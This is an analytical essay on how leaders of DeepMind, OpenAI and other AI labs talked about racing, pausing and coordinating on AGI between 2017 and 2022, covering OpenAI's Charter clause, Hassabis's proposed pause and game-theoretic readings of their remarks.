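The most specific remark from Asilomar came on the Saturday afternoon, in a panel about superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who had helped organise the conference, put questions to nine people, including Hassabis, Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" as one of the topics.

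Hassabis called coordination a core problem. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which safety work is cut because it adds nothing to a system's capability and may even hold it back. He expected this to be a big global issue, and a hard one once national governments were involved. He also said people hadn't thought enough about how many AGIs there should be or who would set their goals.

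He then said that to coordinate, the most capable groups should agree on safety protocols, or perhaps agree "that we should verify these systems, and it's going to take 3 years". He thought that would be good.

These words come from the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, an informal transcription of the video. It misspells speakers' names and runs separate passages together, so it is more reliable for the gist than for the exact wording. The remark about three years begins with an ellipsis, and the omitted part could have contained a condition.

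Even so, Hassabis went further than anyone had in 2014 or 2015. He limited the agreement to the most capable groups, which makes the condition easier to meet than if every developer had to join. He also specified three years, long enough to be a sacrifice for a lab that had to keep a finished system off the market while competitors caught up.

He implied that the agreement would start once there were systems worth verifying, but he didn't say how capable they would have to be. He called the agreement a good thing but didn't compare it with winning alone, so even someone who would break it to reach AGI first could have said the same. He also called the problem hard, but didn't say whether he expected the others to agree.

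Hassabis's version of the pause could only have worked as an agreement between labs. No lab in 2017 could count on being three years ahead of everyone else, so a lab that stopped for that long by itself would probably have been overtaken.

Bostrom doubted that an agreement would come. He said that big forces were pushing AI forward, which made its speed hard to change, and that it might be easier to make sure whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down "for a few months" during the transition. This plan of slowing from a lead would not depend on promises from other developers. His remark referred back to his talk at the conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, said the talk was about how AI control problems interact with governance strategy.

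According to the same transcription, Bostrom said that slow progress would be great but was hard to imagine, because the first to reach superintelligence would have such a large advantage. He could imagine it only with a single developer, who could "then stop and think". This resembles DeepMind's earlier hope for a single project, which OpenAI's founding had ended.

Musk wanted almost the opposite. He said a good future required a faster connection between human brains and machines, and "democratization of AI", so that anyone who wanted the technology could have it. According to Big Think's report on the video, he feared that if a small group held AI's power, its members could become dictators. Bostrom's single developer would have time to be careful, but the world would have to trust that developer completely. Having many developers close to AGI avoids relying on one, but makes a pause very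 hard to arrange, because more of them have to hold back before any one can safely do so.

### Musk asks regulators to make every company pause

One panelist also argued for regulation. The transcription doesn't name him, but he said he dealt all the time with regulators in the aircraft and car industries, which suggests he was Musk. He called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill", but he thought AI should be regulated for the same reason as aircraft, cars, drugs and food, because it can endanger the public.

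On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of the US National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a rare case in which governments had to regulate before something went wrong, because afterwards would be too late. He said a new agency should begin by learning what the companies were doing.

Musk also argued that companies could not solve the problem alone. Conn quotes him as saying that they "kind of have to race": "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." He said regulators should therefore tell all the teams to pause until the regulators were satisfied that it was safe to go on. Otherwise, he said, shareholders would ask why their company wasn't developing AI faster.

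This was the clearest public description of the race by any lab founder up to then. Musk said what he expected rivals to do and wanted the pause to apply to everyone, but he didn't say what his own lab would do if the others stopped voluntarily. His remark fits both games, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in each.

An American regulation would not have covered Chinese developers either. On 21 July, six days after the speech, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the emails from his lawsuit, he wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, add a for-profit business with its own hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some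 unknown date.

Musk could have sincerely wanted a regulator and still planned to compete until one existed. But the founders' answer to a new rival was to build faster with more money, as Altman's had been to Google in 2015.

### The people who saw nothing to slow down for

Three of the best-known people in the industry rejected the premise. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought people might have to deal with evil AI one day, but nobody knew enough yet to do anything useful about it. He also thought the fear of hostile machines distracted from a nearer problem, job losses. At Asilomar he spoke on a panel about automation and work.

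Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered a question about Musk's warnings in a live broadcast on 23 July 2017, eight days after the governors' meeting. He called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". He said AI would soon make cars safer and help doctors diagnose disease, and he questioned arguments for slowing it down because he thought delay would lead to more deaths. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

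LeCun's objections were more technical. In an October 2017 interview, he said that machines could beat people at particular tasks but didn't come close to a rat in general intelligence, so many of the questions people were asking were premature. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and later made that case at length with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In his view, evolution gave humans that drive because they are social animals who compete for rank, and engineers would have no reason to build it into a machine.

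LeCun was right about the machines of 2017, when the best game-playing systems could only play games. But when to prepare for AGI depends on more than how far away it is. The writer Sam Harris had said on the Asilomar panel that fifty or a hundred years is only reassuring if you know how long it will take to build AGI safely. LeCun's second argument answers the fear that machines will want power for its own sake, but not Altman's concern in 2015 that a machine might harm people without any ill will.

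LeCun signed the Asilomar principles despite his doubts. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* cites him as an example of a signatory who was sceptical of existential risk. His signature shows how little the Race Avoidance principle required, since someone can believe that AGI is decades away and harmless and still agree that nobody should cut corners on safety.

Zuckerberg's remarks are harder to reconcile with a pause. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are large may prefer everyone racing to everyone holding back, an ordering called Deadlock. Assurances from rivals won't make a person with that preference stop, and his unwillingness can keep others from holding back too. Suppose one of the Partnership's five founding companies would hold back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that all four others would. If it thought each of them was 90 percent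 likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all four would is about 66 percent, just below its threshold. If it thought Facebook was only 10 percent likely to, with the other three still at 90 percent, the chance would fall to about 7 percent.

The leading labs might have been able to ignore Facebook if it was far enough behind, and perhaps that is why Hassabis spoke only of the most capable groups. But Facebook had money, computers and some of the field's best researchers, and a three-year pause would have given it time to catch up.

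### OpenAI's founders and the fear of a dictator

Musk worried publicly about small groups having too much power, and in private he named DeepMind. In February 2016, while approving higher pay to attract researchers, he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its philosophy of one mind to rule the world.

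By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. They disagreed mainly over control. According to notes that Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, sent to Musk in late August, Brockman and Sutskever insisted on a firm guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. On 13 September Musk proposed that he would clearly control the company at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve people, or perhaps sixteen if the board was really going to decide the fate of the world.

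Sutskever replied a week later, for himself and Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to sole control of AGI. Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever told him he had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. He argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

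In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

Musk answered that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and the negotiations ended.

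Sutskever's email is probably the best evidence from these years of what someone inside a leading lab believed. People in a dispute over control may overstate their fears, but he had little to gain by telling the lab's main donor and its co-chair, in the same message, that he didn't fully trust either of them.

The email bears on how far a promise to slow down could be trusted. Musk had told people who worked with him every week that he would give up control as AGI came near. They thought he might mean it and still change his mind when the time came, so they wanted a structure that didn't depend on his intentions. Hassabis's three years of verification would have required the same people to accept a similar assurance from a competitor they suspected of wanting to rule the world.

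The messages contain little evidence to support their suspicion of Hassabis. Musk disliked what he took to be DeepMind's philosophy, and the others seem to have shared his fear, but they cited nothing that Hassabis had done. His hope for a single project would have looked sinister to anyone who didn't trust the person running it. Fair or not, the suspicion made it harder for them to hold back from racing.

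### Project Mario

Hassabis was meanwhile trying to limit who could control DeepMind. After the safety board's only meeting, at SpaceX, he and Suleyman wanted to change DeepMind's legal position, an effort code-named Project Mario. Their plan included what they called a 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent directors. If DeepMind and Google disagreed about AGI, the independent directors would decide.

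According to Axios's account of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go, Axios reports. Hassabis sought Hoffman's money even though he believed Hoffman was one of the two men who had double-crossed him over OpenAI.

Project Mario is better evidence than a speech because it took effort and put DeepMind's relationship with its owner, Google, at risk. A man who wanted to rule the world through AGI would have had no obvious reason to give three outsiders the deciding votes. But Google owned DeepMind outright and could overrule Hassabis, so a third of the seats would have increased his formal control. The plan shows that he didn't trust Google with the final decision, and that he would accept some check on himself in return for a larger one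 on Google.

DeepMind's private talks with Google also did nothing to reassure OpenAI. The founders who were writing about an AGI dictatorship in September 2017 give no sign of having known about them. A public offer to seat independent directors at DeepMind would have given those founders some reason to worry less, but Hassabis could hardly make that offer while negotiating with Google, which had not agreed to it.

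Google never agreed. The talks had ended by 2021, and DeepMind remained a wholly owned part of Alphabet. This limited what Hassabis could promise anyone else. If independent directors had held the deciding votes, he might have been able to commit DeepMind to three years of verification over Google's objections. Instead, the decision to stop belonged to a company that answered to its shareholders and competed with Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook in several other markets.

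## 2018 to 2022: OpenAI's promise to stop competing and Hassabis's hoped-for pause

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, a few months after the founders fell out over who would control AGI. On 9 April OpenAI published a Charter on how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with any careful competitor that got close to AGI first, and to help that competitor instead. Four years later Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast that near AGI it might be best to pause. Unlike the offers discussed at Asilomar, neither OpenAI's promise nor Hassabis's suggestion depended on other labs restraining themselves too.

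### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

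The promise goes further than slowing down, because OpenAI would give up its own attempt and put its people to work on another lab's. This could reduce the danger by giving the leading lab more time. Suppose that lab is three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops, the leader can spend nine more months on safety without losing first place. If a third lab is only four months behind the leader, OpenAI's stopping gives the leader just one more month.

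In both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, a lab's worst outcome is to stand aside while another lab goes on. But OpenAI had a reason to rank this outcome higher, since it wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Suppose standing aside for a careful competitor was worth 3 to OpenAI instead of 0. If both raced, OpenAI would get only 2, so it should stop once it is sure that the competitor won't. This is true even if OpenAI would most like to win alone, with a payoff of 5 for winning alone and 4 for mutual restraint. Game theorists call that ordering (T > R > S > P) Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve but preferring to swerve rather than crash.

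A lab could therefore be determined to win and still mean the clause sincerely, because it applies only when someone else is about to win. OpenAI made no promise about what it would do if it were close to AGI itself and a careful competitor were slightly behind. It did not commit to slowing down or to letting the other lab check its work. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI thought losing to the right competitor was acceptable, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have given up a win so that both could stop.

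The promise also gave competitors an incentive to keep going, since OpenAI would help one that was two years from AGI but offered nothing to one that slowed down early. OpenAI could have corrected this in the case-by-case agreements by asking for safety measures in return for its help, but it did not commit to doing so.

### Who qualifies, when, and who decides

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". But elsewhere in the Charter it pledged to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", so a value-aligned project would presumably do at least the same.

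In 2018 DeepMind was the lab most likely to trigger OpenAI's promise to stop competing. Musk had told his colleagues early that year that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google unless it changed course. But in September 2017 Sutskever had written that he and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. If they still thought so in April 2018, they would hardly have called his lab value-aligned, and the promise would not have applied to it. Excluding reckless projects makes sense, since helping one would make a catastrophe more likely, but a lab in a race also has an incentive to think badly of whoever is ahead.

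The trigger is more specific than Altman's 2015 "checkpoint" because it includes a number. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the question was whether a project had more than a 50 percent chance of building such systems within two years. But OpenAI wrote only that a typical condition "might be" this one, and two informed people could easily estimate the same project's chances at 35 and 65 percent.

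Two years may also be too little time to negotiate an agreement. If the chance of success is the same each year, a 50 percent chance over two years means about a 29 percent chance in the first year. That is also the chance that an agreement would come too late if it took a year to negotiate.

The condition is hardest to apply in a close race, which is what OpenAI said it was worried about. If OpenAI and a careful competitor each had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the competitor would be close, but nobody could say which would get there first. A chief executive who wanted to keep competing could argue, without contradicting the Charter, that OpenAI might still be first.

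OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project met the conditions. Presumably its board would, but OpenAI named no outside arbiter and gave its employees and competitors no way to ask for a ruling. The other lab would also have to agree, and a lab about to build AGI might not want a rival's researchers in its offices. Competition authorities might object to two leading companies agreeing not to compete.

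The clause left much open, but OpenAI did attach a possible financial cost to the Charter. When it set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said that investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. The agreements weakened an investor's grounds for complaint if OpenAI one day stopped competing, but they did not give anyone outside OpenAI the power to make it stop.

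### Staying at the cutting edge

Directly after the clause, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expected to need "substantial resources".

The two commitments can be consistent if they apply at different times. OpenAI would compete hard while AGI was far off and stop if someone better placed came close to building it. A lab with no advanced systems would have little help to offer, and other labs might not listen to it.

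OpenAI's commitment to stay in front made its promise to stop competing less likely to matter, because a competitor was less likely to come close to AGI first if OpenAI was ahead. Staying in front also meant raising money from people who expected a return and hiring researchers who wanted to build AGI themselves, and both groups would have reasons to deny that the moment to stop had come. A strong OpenAI would also push other labs to move faster, leaving less time for safety precautions, which was the problem OpenAI was worried about.

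In an on-stage interview with the journalist Connie Loizos in May 2019, Altman said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach. He argued for capping investors' profits because it would not be okay for one group of investors to have all of that. Someone who thinks the prize is that large and expects to keep it will find racing alone very attractive, and may be in a prisoner's dilemma even if he also thinks the danger is serious. Capping profits reduces that temptation for investors, but less so for founders, who may care more about deciding what happens to the world than about money.

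The Charter also made the trigger harder to observe. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research at the time, but expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns. This is understandable, since published methods also help careless labs, but it would mean that outsiders knew least about each lab's progress close to AGI, when OpenAI would need to judge whether a competitor was two years away.

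### How OpenAI's staff explained the Charter

Nine days after the Charter came out, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he gave Congress the Charter's full text but did not discuss the stop-and-assist clause. He presented the Charter as an example of a norm he wanted to spread, that of making it "easier and more acceptable" for private companies to commit publicly to standards that fit the technology's impact.

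Clark thought that norms should come before laws. He argued that if developers first settled on shared conventions, these could become "templates for law" and make regulation much easier to apply later. As evidence that norms work, he said that operators had usually made substantive changes when researchers exposed bias in their AI systems. Bias is a fairly easy case, because fixing a biased product costs a company little and may win it customers, whereas a company that stopped competing near AGI would be giving up its main purpose.

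He also told Congress that his recommendations would let the United States lead AI development, and that leading would let it coordinate the global response. OpenAI had made the same argument for itself in the Charter, saying it needed to be in front to influence how others behaved. But any competitor can use this argument, and if they all do, the result is a race.

Clark's comments on measurement are the part of his testimony most relevant to the clause. He said that people lacked many of the basic inputs needed to measure how AI was likely to evolve. Companies building self-driving cars, for instance, kept their performance figures secret. He proposed that the government run more competitions, make one agency, perhaps the standards institute NIST, the leading measurer of AI, and consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress from 1972 to 1995. Nobody could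 say with confidence that a competitor had a better-than-even chance of building AGI in two years if even progress on self-driving cars couldn't be measured. Better public measurement would also have helped any agreement between labs.

In a July 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, treated unsafe competition as a collective action problem. They listed five things that make cooperation easier: trust between developers, a large shared benefit from cooperating, little loss if only the other side defects, little advantage from defecting oneself, and a large shared loss if everybody defects. In the formula for the threshold belief, trust raises p, a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. The other four lower the threshold that p has to reach, by raising R and S and lowering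 T and P. So some of OpenAI's own researchers thought the incentives could change, a more hopeful view than the one Altman had given Musk in 2015.

The director Tonje Hessen Schei filmed Sutskever between 2016 and 2019, and the Guardian released the footage in 2023. In it, he said that teams in an arms race to build AGI would have less time to make sure that it cared deeply for humans, and that it would be important for several countries to cooperate in building it. He shared the Charter's worry about racing, but his remedy was different and closer to the hope for a single project. He didn't say what OpenAI should do if the countries failed to cooperate, and the range of dates doesn't show whether he spoke before or after signing up to the Charter.

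### Anthropic as a test of the clause

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, a competitor run by people who had worked at OpenAI when it wrote the clause. Clark, who had presented the Charter to Congress, was one of the co-founders.

On paper, Anthropic met the first two conditions. Its founders had followed the Charter and had left OpenAI because they worried about safety. But OpenAI's leaders may have found this hard to acknowledge, because agreeing that Anthropic was a safety-conscious project worth assisting would have meant taking its founders' criticism of OpenAI seriously.

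Anthropic did not meet the other two conditions, because it was neither close to AGI nor ahead of OpenAI. It had no product, and it raised $124 million in its first funding round, compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. Leading researchers did not think that anyone else was within two years of AGI either. In a February 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, excerpted in the forum post *DeepMind* (2022), Legg said he still thought there was about a 50-50 chance of AGI by around 2030. If the chance was the same in each of those eight years, the probability that any lab would build AGI within two years was about 16 percent, and Anthropic's own chance must have been smaller.

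OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing in 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI did not announce that it would stop. The clause did not require it to. Someone may have raised the question privately, but it would have been premature to invoke the clause in public.

So Anthropic's founding doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, which was designed to take effect only close to AGI. It did nothing to keep careful researchers in one organisation or to stop them from becoming competitors years earlier. Each new lab also adds a rival that the others must trust before they can safely hold back.

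In a March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic described a decision from this period that looks like restraint. It wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. If so, Amodei's company gave up the chance to release a chatbot months before OpenAI's ChatGPT. But the account comes from the company itself and dates from after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic stood to benefit from a reputation for patience. The restraint also applied only to release, since Anthropic had still trained the model. In the same essay, Anthropic argued that some safety research requires working with the most capable models, much as OpenAI had argued that it needed to be at the cutting edge.

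### Hassabis on a pause

On 15 March 2022, DeepMind ended the second season of its podcast with a long interview of Hassabis. The presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". Hassabis began his answer with "Potentially", according to DeepMind's transcript.

He added that he had always imagined that as they got closer to the gray zone, the best thing might be to "pause the pushing of the performance of these systems". Researchers could then analyse the systems "down to minute detail" and "maybe even prove things mathematically", so that they knew the systems' limits.

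Hassabis credited Fry with the phrase "gray zone", but in the published transcript the earlier passage that fits is his own. He had said that AGI would probably come step by step until it crossed a threshold, and that things would start to feel "interesting and strange" in a "middle zone" before that. He named three signs to look for on the way:

- A system has a truly original idea, such as a new scientific theory that holds up.
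- It comes up with a problem of its own that it wants to solve.
- It starts to seem sentient or aware, which he said no existing system did.

Hassabis described these signs when Fry asked about the day AGI arrives, before she brought up a pause. Readers can reasonably connect the signs to the pause, but he never said that a particular sign would make DeepMind stop.

Hassabis's definition of AGI was less demanding than OpenAI's. He meant a system that can do a wide variety of cognitive tasks at a human level, and he said he wouldn't be "super surprised" if it came in the next decade or two. OpenAI's definition required systems to outperform people at most valuable work. DeepMind might therefore think it had entered the gray zone while OpenAI thought AGI was still years away.

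The mathematical part of the plan was ambitious, because in 2022 researchers could prove only narrow facts about neural networks, such as that tiny changes to an image would not alter how a small network labelled it. Proving that an AGI was safe would also require an exact definition of safe behaviour. Hassabis had touched on this difficulty earlier in the interview, when he said a general system would need something like a set of values. If its goal is to keep humans happy, he asked, which humans, and what does happiness mean? He thought philosophers, sociologists and psychologists would have to help.

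He imagined all the world's greatest minds working on the problem during the pause, like "Avengers Assembled", a reference to the superhero film. He had talked to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and argued to people like him that the problem was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. When Fry asked whether Tao had agreed to be one of his Avengers, Hassabis said, "I didn't quite tell him the full plan of that."

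Hassabis had not yet turned this hope into a plan. Nobody had agreed to come, and he named no place, budget or length for the pause. In 2017 he had mentioned three years of verification and an agreement among the most capable groups. Now he described more fully what the researchers would do, but left out the other labs.

Hassabis also told Fry why he thought a pause would have a downside. He believed that climate change, inequality and the loss of the natural world were getting worse, and said he would be extremely worried about humanity's ability to solve them if AI were not coming. Zuckerberg had argued against slowing down in 2017 for a similar reason. Hassabis still thought a pause might be right, which suggests that he took the danger seriously. But he also told Fry that a good outcome was very plausible, and that one of his biggest worries was how people would use AI before AGI arrived.

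### The comparison with CERN

Hassabis's gathering of scientists sounds like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up in 1954 to share machines and their cost. He did not mention CERN in the 2022 interview, but he was making the comparison by October 2023, when he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see the equivalent of a CERN for AI safety. In a 2024 interview that returned to the Avengers idea, he said he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI.

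The word "still" implies that he had held the view for some time, and he may have. But a group of mathematicians studying finished systems during a pause is different from an international laboratory with governments as members. Attributing the laboratory idea to him in 2022 would make his early thinking look more developed than it was and add governments to a proposal he had addressed to scientists.

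### What listeners doubted

One commenter on the LessWrong post with excerpts from the podcast asked how sure Hassabis was that his signs would appear before AGI, or long enough before it to leave time for a pause. Another part of the interview makes this concern more serious. When Fry asked whether an AI could win a Nobel Prize, Hassabis said that the credit should go to people at least until "full AGI", which he described as a sentient system that has picked the problem itself, formed a hypothesis and solved it. These are nearly the same traits he had listed as signs on the way to AGI. If these traits appear only with AGI itself, a lab that waits for them will pause too late.

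The same reader asked why the work should wait at all. If there is important work for the world's best mathematicians, they could start now, and some of it would get done even if most of them never came. Hassabis could have answered that it is hard to analyse systems that don't exist yet, and that DeepMind was already researching ways to interpret its language models, though he told Fry there was "a long way to go" on that. This would justify leaving some of the analysis until later, but not waiting to recruit people, since a mathematician new to the field might need years to contribute.

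Hassabis didn't say in his answer whether he thought a global pause was plausible, what the plan for one was, or whether he only meant that DeepMind might stop. A pause by DeepMind alone would have had the same weakness as three years of checking by one lab in 2017, since competitors could overtake it. Four years later he was more explicit about the difficulty. "We're only one actor in this now," he told Fortune (2026), adding that there were five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese labs.

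In *DeepMind*, another reader doubted that Hassabis could stop even his own lab. The reader suspected that he was counting on a clear alarm and on a safety committee inside DeepMind that would then halt everything. Press reports had given the reader the impression that the committee had never used its power and might be a rubber stamp. The reader argued that Google would ignore it once real money was at stake. The failure of Project Mario supports this view, because DeepMind's founders would not have spent years asking for a structure with independent directors if they already had the power they wanted. Hassabis didn't reply in the discussion.

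Sundar Pichai, who ran Google and, from December 2019, Alphabet, could overrule Hassabis. In a Financial Times article of 20 January 2020, Pichai wrote that AI was too important not to regulate and that the only question was how. He wanted rules in proportion to the risk and more agreement between countries. He thought existing laws, such as Europe's data protection regulation, could serve as a foundation. His examples of harm included deepfakes and misuse of facial recognition.

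Pichai's article was not about AGI, and he didn't propose that anyone slow down. A company that sells AI products can want sensible product rules for ordinary reasons, such as preferring one set of rules to many. So we can infer little from the article about what he would have done if Hassabis had asked him for three years of checking while Microsoft and OpenAI carried on. The decision would have been Pichai's, so this left a large gap in what anyone outside Google could have known in 2022.

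### The TIME interview, on the boundary

The journalist Billy Perrigo asked Hassabis the question about Google directly in an interview for TIME. Perrigo recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) that the interview took place in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. TIME published the resulting article, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, on 12 January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

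Because of the delay, the interview can't explain anything competitors did in 2022. The article also compares a DeepMind chatbot with ChatGPT, so Perrigo wrote or updated part of it after ChatGPT's release. His 2025 recollection securely dates only two of Hassabis's remarks to November 2022. Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and he compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

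Hassabis asks for care in both remarks but doesn't mention a pause in either. Time refers to his "calls for the AI race to slow down", but the words it quotes are milder. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged his competitors to be more cautious than before. He named no condition that would trigger a slowdown, and he didn't offer to slow DeepMind down in return.

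Perrigo learned little about DeepMind's power over its owner. Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet had said publicly what legal means DeepMind had to stop Alphabet from misusing its AI. Hassabis would not confirm that the independent ethics board from the 2014 sale existed, saying it was "all confidential", and said the arrangements had since "evolved". DeepMind had an internal review committee under its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. When the committee's members disagreed, DeepMind's executives made the final decision. When Perrigo asked Ibrahim what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

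This is as close as DeepMind came to answering the doubts about Google, but it does not resolve them. A committee that reports to DeepMind's executives can restrain DeepMind's researchers, but not Alphabet. The confidential terms may have included stronger protections, but competitors could not see them and so had no reason to think DeepMind was more likely to stop.

At the end of March 2022, two weeks after the podcast interview, Hassabis's lab, DeepMind, published its Chinchilla research when holding it back would have meant a sacrifice. The paper showed that many leading language models were too large for the amount of text their developers had trained them on. With the same computing power, a smaller model trained on more text would do better. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and outperformed it. Any lab could use the finding to build more capable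 systems for the same money.

Hassabis told Perrigo that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the result would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, in part because "we weren't the only people to know". He may have been right that others already had the result, in which case DeepMind would have lost the credit by keeping it secret and protected nobody. But a lab head can reason the same way about a pause, and conclude that stopping achieves nothing if other labs will get there regardless.

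DeepMind was also considering a limited release of its chatbot, Sparrow, in 2023. Hassabis said it was right to be cautious and to wait for features such as citing sources. He also complained of "freeloaders" who read other labs' research and contributed none, including nation states he declined to name, and he suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings. OpenAI had predicted the same for itself in 2018. Publishing less would keep dangerous methods from careless developers, but it would also give DeepMind and OpenAI fewer ways to see how close the other was to AGI.

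## Do the remarks made before 2023 fit an assurance game?

By the end of 2022, leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly supported regulation, cooperation, verification and a pause. If they were in an assurance game, they preferred stopping together to winning alone, and raced only because they distrusted each other. Their remarks are consistent with this, but most omit what a rival would have needed to know before holding back.

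| Speaker and date | Outcome preferred | Condition | Trigger | Belief about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | Some regulatory oversight of AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman, March 2015 | Regulation that slows careless developers and speeds up careful ones | Governments make the rules | "A certain checkpoint", not specified | Most companies would obey the law |
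| Signatories of the Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis, January 2017 | Time to verify systems, perhaps three years | The most capable groups agree | Systems worth verifying (implied) | Coordination is hard; no estimate |
| Musk, July 2017 | A pause for every team | A regulator imposes it | Not stated | They will race and "crush" a company that doesn't |
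| OpenAI, April 2018 | Helping a careful competitor finish first | The competitor is value-aligned and safety-conscious | Typically, a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years | Worry about a late race; no estimate |
| Sutskever, filmed 2016 to 2019 | Several countries building AGI together | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis, March 2022 | A pause in improving performance while scientists analyse the systems | Not stated | The gray zone before AGI | Not stated |
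| Hassabis, November 2022 | Not "moving fast and breaking things" | Not stated | Not stated | Some don't realise the material is dangerous |

Of the 27 entries for conditions, triggers and beliefs, 14 are missing. Nobody estimated the probability that rivals would hold back, and only OpenAI gave a number for its trigger.

Nobody compared stopping together with winning alone, which is the comparison that distinguishes an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI came closest in its Charter, but there it compared helping a careful competitor win with racing against it to the end. We can't tell from the remarks which game the labs were in. But the remarks fit some explanations better than others, and the explanations predict different behaviour after 2022, when labs had more to lose by keeping promises to slow down or cooperate.

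### Four ways to read the remarks

Hassabis's remark at Asilomar is the best evidence for an assurance game, because he imagined the most capable groups agreeing to a delay despite its downsides. The best evidence against it is Altman's 2019 remark that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", since few people would give up that much value just because a rival had stopped.

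Labs in an assurance game would keep racing after 2022 as long as they distrusted one another. They would also want ways to check on each other, and each would slow down once it could see that its main rivals had. If a lab saw that its rivals had paused and used the time to pull ahead, that would count heavily against this reading. But checks might not be enough near the end of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as an investment that firms can time, and finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable.

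The labs may instead have been in a prisoner's dilemma and simply have said agreeable things. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an international race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures how much the opponent's capability reduces that security. An economy that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both cut alignment work to the minimum.

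This conclusion depends on the security formula leaving out any loss from a catastrophe. A lab head who thinks AGI might kill everyone, including himself, has a reason to hold back that the formula omits. Even without that reason, the formula gives a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. If two equal economies slow down together, each loses some capability and gains ψ times as much from its opponent's loss. With ψ below 1, both would prefer to keep racing, which makes the game Deadlock.

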